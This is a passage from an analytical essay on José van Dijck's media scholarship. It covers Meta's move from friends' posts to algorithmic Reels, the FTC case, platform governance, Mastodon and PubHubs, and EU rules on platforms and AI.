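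In January 2025 Americans spent 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. In two years the share had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. Much of that time had gone to short videos called Reels. Meta calls these "unconnected content" because they come from accounts the viewer has neither befriended nor followed. An algorithm picks them based on the viewer's interests.

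Meta had a reason to stress these numbers, since the less its apps depended on friends, the more they resembled TikTok and the weaker the accusation of monopoly became. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that Meta relies on them again in its appeal brief. The FTC was still trying to revive the case in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Law360 reports the agency's argument that the judge should have asked whether Meta was a monopolist in 2020, when the FTC sued, rather than at the time of the trial. The date could matter a great deal because the apps change so fast. But the appeal is about how to define a monopoly and which date to judge it by, and neither side's victory would change Meta's figures on friends' posts.

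One could read the decline as the end of van Dijck's story, with engineering finally displacing connectedness. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that the company had put Reels into every tab of the app. Users told Meta in surveys that they wanted to see more from their friends. Even the court's finding that friend lists had gone "stale" can support this reading. The court attributed this to time, as people kept their friends from ten years ago and made new ones offline. But Facebook had also spent years suggesting people users might know and storing every tie in the same format, so it probably helped fill those lists with people whose news users didn't much want.

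The US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the FTC's version of this argument, that Meta had neglected friends because it faced no competition. Friends were posting less, and an internal Instagram presentation said that the ranking algorithm was unlikely to explain the decline and that the app was running out of friends' posts to show. Smartphones had made it easy to send a picture to a group chat instead of to a thousand acquaintances, and faster networks had made video practical. TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, then drew people away until Meta copied it with Reels. Reels carried fewer advertisements than the rest of the app and cost Meta revenue at first, which is evidence against the view that the company squeezed out friends simply for money.

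Meta had run the kind of experiment that Couldry's argument requires. When Facebook showed some users 20 percent more content from friends and others 20 percent less, the time they spent there hardly changed. When Instagram withheld Reels from one group, users who had Reels spent almost 50 percent more time on the app than that group. The Reels result does not fit Gillespie's image of reeds, because it shows that a designer can change what people do on a vast scale, though Meta learned which change to make from a competitor.

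The judge took these results as evidence of what users want, but van Dijck's distinction is useful against that inference. Minutes measure how long an app holds someone's attention, not how much she values a friend's message, and a ten-second picture of a new baby may matter more to her than an hour of Reels. The experiments also don't explain why friends stopped posting. If fewer people see a post, fewer reply, and whoever wrote it has less reason to write another. The new feed may therefore have worsened the shortage of friends' posts that Meta then cited as a reason for it.

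The other reading is that recommendation no longer needs the ties at the centre of the book, and the evidence supports this reading better for the business as it now works. In 2012 the software inferred Ana's interests partly from Ben and his cycling friends. TikTok's main feed, where users spend more than 70 percent of their time on the app, is based on what each person watches. If Ana watches a mountain race to the end, the software can infer that she likes bicycles without data about her friends. Meta's projected rate of return rose as its apps moved in this direction, which would be hard to explain if its profits still depended on friends' posts.

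Friends still share things through these companies' products. According to the court, people now do this mostly in private messages, and a typical user sends a friend or a group chat a video that an algorithm chose. Van Dijck's definition of connectivity covers the link between the user and the video, because it includes links between people and things. Her history explains less of that link, because it describes companies that depended on people's wish to keep in touch, while the video requires only the user's attention.

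## From the book's last chapter to the governance of platforms and AI

Van Dijck's last chapter is titled "The Ecosystem of Connective Media: Lock In, Fence Off, Opt Out?" According to Casey McArdle's review of the book, van Dijck goes through the six elements again in this chapter, now for all five platforms together. It is the kind of chapter Kaun had wanted, one that cuts across the sites.

### Why leaving was hard

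The companies watched each other closely. When Google+ let people sort their contacts into circles, Facebook promptly offered an iPhone app that sorted friends into groups. The companies also expanded into other services. Facebook bought Instagram and partnered with the ticket seller Ticketmaster and the games company Zynga, while Google added a payment service and an operating system. People could log in to Vimeo or the sports site ESPN with a Facebook account. In her February 2013 blog post, van Dijck wrote that four chains of platforms, headed by Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, increasingly dominated social life online.

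Suppose Ana had deleted her Facebook account in 2012. Ben and the others would have stayed. She would have needed a new login for every site she had entered through Facebook, and if she had moved her pictures to Instagram, she would still have been dealing with the same company. Van Dijck described Google and Facebook as "ubiquitous" and "inescapable" (p. 166). "Inescapable" is a slight overstatement, since many of Flickr's members had already left it, but most people who left one big platform ended up on another.

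There was little public space to move to. Van Dijck noted that many smaller platforms, some of them nonprofit, "seem to be pushed away from public view" (p. 176), and she wrote in the blog post that the ecosystem "has no separate spaces for the 'public'". Wikipedia is the obvious exception, but she seems to have been unsure even about that. The table of contents on the bookseller Fishpond's site lists a section of the Wikipedia chapter titled "A Nonmarket Space in the Ecosystem?"

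Van Dijck put some hope in a new generation of activists. McArdle asked who would police them, since they answer to no shareholders or regulators. In her later work, van Dijck relied much more on public institutions, which are accountable.

Van Dijck ended the blog post by writing that common public values "such as independence, trust, or equal opportunities" were ready for reassessment if they were to survive. This idea connects the book to that later work. She did not say who should reassess these values or how anyone could tell whether a platform had respected them. The book is a history and a diagnosis, and her account of schools and hospitals, her criteria for designing platforms and most of her writing about regulation came later.

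### From social media to schools and taxis

The first extension came within months. Van Dijck and Poell (2013), in *Understanding Social Media Logic*, argued that the logic of social media was "gradually invading all areas of public life", including politics, activism, and law and order. They named four principles:

- Programmability means that a platform's code steers what users do, while users can influence the results to some extent by what they post and share.
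- Popularity means that the platform measures what draws attention and then gives it more.
- Connectivity keeps roughly the meaning it has in the book.
- Datafication means turning things that nobody used to record, such as a passing interest, into data.

When a police force appeals on Facebook for witnesses to a burglary, the appeal competes with holiday pictures. An officer who notices that people share posts with dogs in them may start adding dogs, even though nobody at Facebook told the police to do so. Institutions had long adapted to television similarly, by speaking in soundbites, and van Dijck and Poell thought the logics of television and social media were becoming entangled. The book had used "connectivity" to name the whole culture. Van Dijck and Poell now treated it as one of four principles, which made the term more precise but weakened its contrast with connectedness.

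In 2015 Couldry and van Dijck reduced the list to datafication, manipulation and commoditization, and insisted that the last two were built into platforms from the start and did not just follow from collecting data. *The Platform Society* (2018), which van Dijck wrote with Poell and Martijn de Waal, similarly lists datafication, commodification and selection. "Selection" is a milder word than "manipulation" and a more useful one, because it covers practices that need not mislead anybody, such as the star ratings that passengers give drivers.

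A ride through Uber involves all three mechanisms. The app records where and when the passenger travels (datafication). The company turns the ride, and potentially the record of it, into something it can sell (commodification). Ratings and software help decide which driver gets which passenger (selection). The book examines how these mechanisms work in news, urban transport, health and education. It distinguishes "infrastructural" platforms, which belong to Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, from "sectoral" ones such as Uber and Airbnb, which specialise in one activity. Sectoral platforms often depend on those five companies for maps, logins, app stores or computing.

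The larger change from 2013 is that van Dijck and her co-authors test whether a company's private goals are compatible with public values. A city can require its buses to serve a poor suburb, whereas a ride company can concentrate on profitable areas. Jean-Christophe Plantin (2018), in *Review essay*, lists the defences that companies use in such cases: their rides are cheaper, their health apps give patients control, and anyone can take their online courses. He finds these arguments inadequate given the surveillance of students or the lack of universal access to transport. He admired the book, particularly because applying the same three mechanisms to four sectors brings out the differences. For example, a course platform records how fast students learn, but the genetic testing company 23andMe went much further in selling the data it collected, through partnerships with drug companies.

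In a review also titled *The Platform Society*, Andrea Miconi (2020) called the book an excellent essay but doubted that it amounted to a theory of society. Miconi pointed out that the big five have very different businesses: Apple is basically an industrial company that sells devices, while Amazon uses data mostly to profile its market. This objection is fair, but it applies less to the 2013 book, where van Dijck examined each platform's business model separately. Miconi also found very little about work, even though conflicts over the pay and status of app workers were well known by then. This gap is surprising because labour had been one of van Dijck's main subjects in 2009.

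Miconi's last objection is theoretical. "Commodification" is a Marxist term, and Marx held that capital extracts value before anyone meets in a market. Miconi considers this incompatible with the three authors' description of platforms as "multisided markets", where different groups come together and value takes shape. The two ideas would be incompatible if the authors relied on Marx's theory of where profit comes from. But most of their argument relies only on the observation that companies now sell things that nobody used to sell, which a reader can accept without taking a side on Marx.

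### The tree

Van Dijck next compared the whole platform system to a tree in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2021), which a Brazilian journal published in Portuguese as *Ver a Floresta por suas Árvores* (2022). The roots are cables, data centres, chips and the protocols that carry data. The branches are sectors such as health and education. The trunk between them consists of services that nearly everything else uses, including search, logins, payments, app stores and social networks. Van Dijck rejected the usual metaphor of a "stack" of layers because it suggests separate blocks that can go in any order, while in practice some platforms control what passes to the others.

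She uses the tree to explain three ways power becomes concentrated. A company can own services at several levels (vertical integration), make its services so basic that others cannot do without them (infrastructuralization), or carry its data and software from one sector into another (cross-sectorization). Her example of vertical integration is Dutch schools. In the Reimagining the Internet podcast interview *The Netherlands’ most important sociologist is building the other DPI*, she said that 80 percent of the country's primary schools used Google's infrastructure, with Google's search and classroom software on top of it.

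The picture of the tree makes it very clear that public bodies are almost absent from the trunk. Its drawback is that a tree grows by itself, with nobody responsible for its shape, whereas Facebook bought Instagram because its managers decided to. Van Dijck, van Es and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction*, reject the idea that digital technologies are "inevitable forces of nature", which is a good reason not to take the tree too literally.

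Companies that control the lower levels can also exclude others. In 2021 van Dijck, Tim de Winkel and Mirko Tobias Schäfer wrote about "deplatformization", in which technology companies refuse basic services to a whole platform, pushing it to the edge of the ecosystem. Plantin mentions a similar case, the extremist website Daily Stormer. Social media companies banned it, then GoDaddy stopped hosting it, and then Cloudflare, which helps deliver websites to visitors, dropped it, all without a decision by a court or parliament.

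### Six elements for building a platform

After Elon Musk bought Twitter, many of its users tried Mastodon, a network of thousands of independently run servers called "instances". Sanders and van Dijck (2025), in *Governing the Digital Society*, argue that decentralisation is a series of separate choices, each trading some of one public value for more of another. They identify six elements, crediting van Dijck's 2013 book for the approach. Admirers of decentralised networks, by contrast, tend to treat them as the opposite of Facebook in every respect.

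| Element in 2025 | Place in the 2013 book | Example of a conflict between values |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Technology | Transparency and ease of use |
| Protocols | Technology | Open access and secure identification |
| Servers | Technology | Privacy and ease of use |
| Content moderation | Governance | Free speech and safety |
| Ownership | Ownership | Democratic control and efficiency |
| Business model | Business model | Privacy and a stable income |

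The organisational half is nearly the same as in 2013, except that governance is narrowed to moderation. The technical half divides the old element of technology into three. Users and content no longer have their own headings, which makes sense for a design tool because designers cannot control what people will do with the protocol they choose. But someone who followed only the new list could design a good network without asking whether anyone wanted to use it. Sanders and van Dijck partly make up for this by returning often to ease of use, and they note that Mastodon disappointed many of the people who fled there from Twitter.

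Their best example of a conflict is Gab, a far-right platform that set up its own Mastodon instance in 2019. Mastodon's openness made this possible. The network had no central login for excluding repeat offenders, and its communities had no common rules, although they later proposed some. Matrix, another decentralised protocol, can offer a single point of entry where users identify themselves, but this makes the network less open. A partial solution is an electronic identity that reveals only one fact, such as that a user is over 18. It protects privacy but is less familiar to people than a password.

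Funding is another source of conflict. Mastodon carries no advertising, and its founder, Eugen Rochko, turned down venture capital. About 8,500 donors were giving it about €30,000 a month, which left little for security or a better interface, and volunteers moderated the content. Sanders and van Dijck suggest subscriptions, an idea that Flickr's history since 2018 gives some support. They also report that about two-thirds of Mastodon's users were on instances hosted by three cloud companies, with 30 percent on Amazon. A network can therefore have thousands of independent owners in the branches of van Dijck's tree and still depend on one of the big five companies further down.

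The chapter does not rank the values or say who should decide when they conflict. Sanders and van Dijck want designers to make their choices explicit to users. This is a modest demand, but meeting it would have made a big difference when Facebook introduced Timeline.

### PubHubs

Van Dijck is also trying to build the public space she found lacking in 2013. With Bart Jacobs she is developing PubHubs, a decentralised, open-source, nonprofit network for Dutch public organisations, and she has put a small part of her 2021 Spinoza Prize money into it. She also works with PublicSpaces, a coalition of some 45 to 50 organisations that includes public broadcasters. Geert-Jan Bogaerts of the broadcaster VPRO started the coalition after noticing a contradiction in his own job. Dutch public broadcasters have to show that people visit their websites, but the standard way to count visits was Google Analytics,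 which tracks the visitors.

The organisations need different things. Patient groups may want a room where 20 to 50 people can talk under pseudonyms, with moderators they already know. A broadcaster may want to hold a discussion with 10,000 viewers or more after a documentary. A library could run a book club for children instead of leaving it to TikTok. None of them needs three billion users, and van Dijck doubts that one company can moderate that many people.

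In the same interview, her host Ethan Zuckerman pointed out that nobody may come. Van Dijck replied that the organisations could pool their audiences, and that 90 percent of those people had little interest in taking part in anything global. She gave no source for that figure. Her answer is convincing for the patients, who already know each other and would lose nothing by moving their conversation, but less so for a debating centre that puts lectures on YouTube so that strangers will find them. PubHubs is designed for connectedness among people with a reason to meet, so it would be unfair to judge it by whether it replaces YouTube.

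### Europe's rules

Van Dijck has also looked to the European Union, which adopted two laws on platforms in 2022. The Digital Services Act sets rules for how platforms handle illegal content and explain moderation. The Digital Markets Act limits what the largest companies, called "gatekeepers", may do to competitors and customers. In the interview she welcomed the EU as a new regulatory force that could put "some fences" around American and Chinese companies.

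One remedy she discussed was interoperability, which lets services from different companies work together. This only partly reversed her 2013 complaint that the ecosystem was "a nirvana of interoperability", because she had been objecting to companies that connected their services on their own terms and pressed for deregulation. A regulator could instead require Google to let schools run non-Google software on their laptops, which would make it easier for them to leave Google.

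By 2026 she was more critical of how the EU makes its rules. In *Shared responsibility, unequal power* (Papaevangelou, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), she and four co-authors examine the two platform laws together with the AI Act and the European Media Freedom Act. All four laws give roles to many "stakeholders", such as companies, regulators, researchers and civil society groups. The authors compare these stakeholders' formal powers, resources and links with one another across eight functions, from agenda-setting to enforcement. They conclude that the arrangement favours industry and technical experts over groups that represent the public interest.

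They pay particular attention to standardization bodies. A law may require an AI system to be accurate and robust, but committees of experts do much of the work of defining what that means in practice. A large company can afford to send engineers to these meetings for years, while a patients' association probably cannot. In technical standards, as in Facebook's default settings, a dull detail can determine what effect a much-debated principle has.

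### AI

Van Dijck's recent writing on AI is mostly about European policy. In AlgoSoc's *Bigger And Faster Or Better And Greener?* (2025), she and Rianne Riemens criticise the European Commission for promising fast growth, democratic safeguards and sustainability in its AI Continent Action Plan without saying which comes first. (AlgoSoc is a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values that van Dijck helps to lead.) They argue that American companies take advantage of this. In April 2025 OpenAI told Europeans that it wanted AI developed "by Europe, in Europe, for Europe". A month later its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate he hoped the whole world would use American technology. Google published a European report on how AI could help the climate, and then an American one that did not mention sustainability.

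Van Dijck had treated Facebook's use of "sharing" in much the same way. Comparing what a company tells two audiences is a good way to expose rhetoric, but it cannot establish the article's other main claim, that bigger and faster AI is "simply incompatible" with greener and better AI. That claim depends on how much energy the new data centres use and where the energy comes from, and van Dijck and Riemens give no figures for either.

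In *Europe wrote the AI rulebook. Can it deliver on its ambitions?*, Helberger, van Dijck and de Vreese (2025) urged the EU to enforce the AI Act despite pressure from American companies to delay it. They argued that clear rules also help the market, because doctors and farmers can more easily find AI they trust and investors face fewer legal risks. They also argued that replacing an American cloud giant with a European one would not make Europe more democratic. Flickr's change of direction under SmugMug supports this last point, since the owner's nationality is an unlikely explanation for it.

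Van Dijck does sometimes treat nationality as important, however. AlgoSoc lists a Dutch opinion piece of April 2026 in which she called for keeping DigiD, the login that people in the Netherlands use for government services, out of American hands. The two positions are compatible, because European ownership may not be enough to make a search engine serve the public, while foreign control of a national login is a risk under any business model. Logins are part of the trunk in her tree, and DigiD is one of the few logins there that a state provides.

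None of this requires a new theory of AI, and van Dijck and her co-editors treat platforms and AI in one volume because they consider them closely connected. Others think generative AI needs an account of its own. A preprint, *From the Platform Society to the AI Society*, accepts that generative AI grew out of the platform economy but argues that, while platforms decide what people see, the makers of language models shape "what can be said, thought, and imagined", and so govern cognition as well as interaction.

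That is too strong, because people can disbelieve a chatbot, ask another one or close the window. But it points to a real difference. If Ana asks a chatbot which bicycle to buy, the answer need not come from Ben, a shop or any other user, because the software writes it. Van Dijck could still ask who owns the chatbot, what its terms allow and how it makes money. Her 2013 list separated technology, users and content because users supplied the content and technology arranged it, whereas a chatbot both supplies and arranges content.
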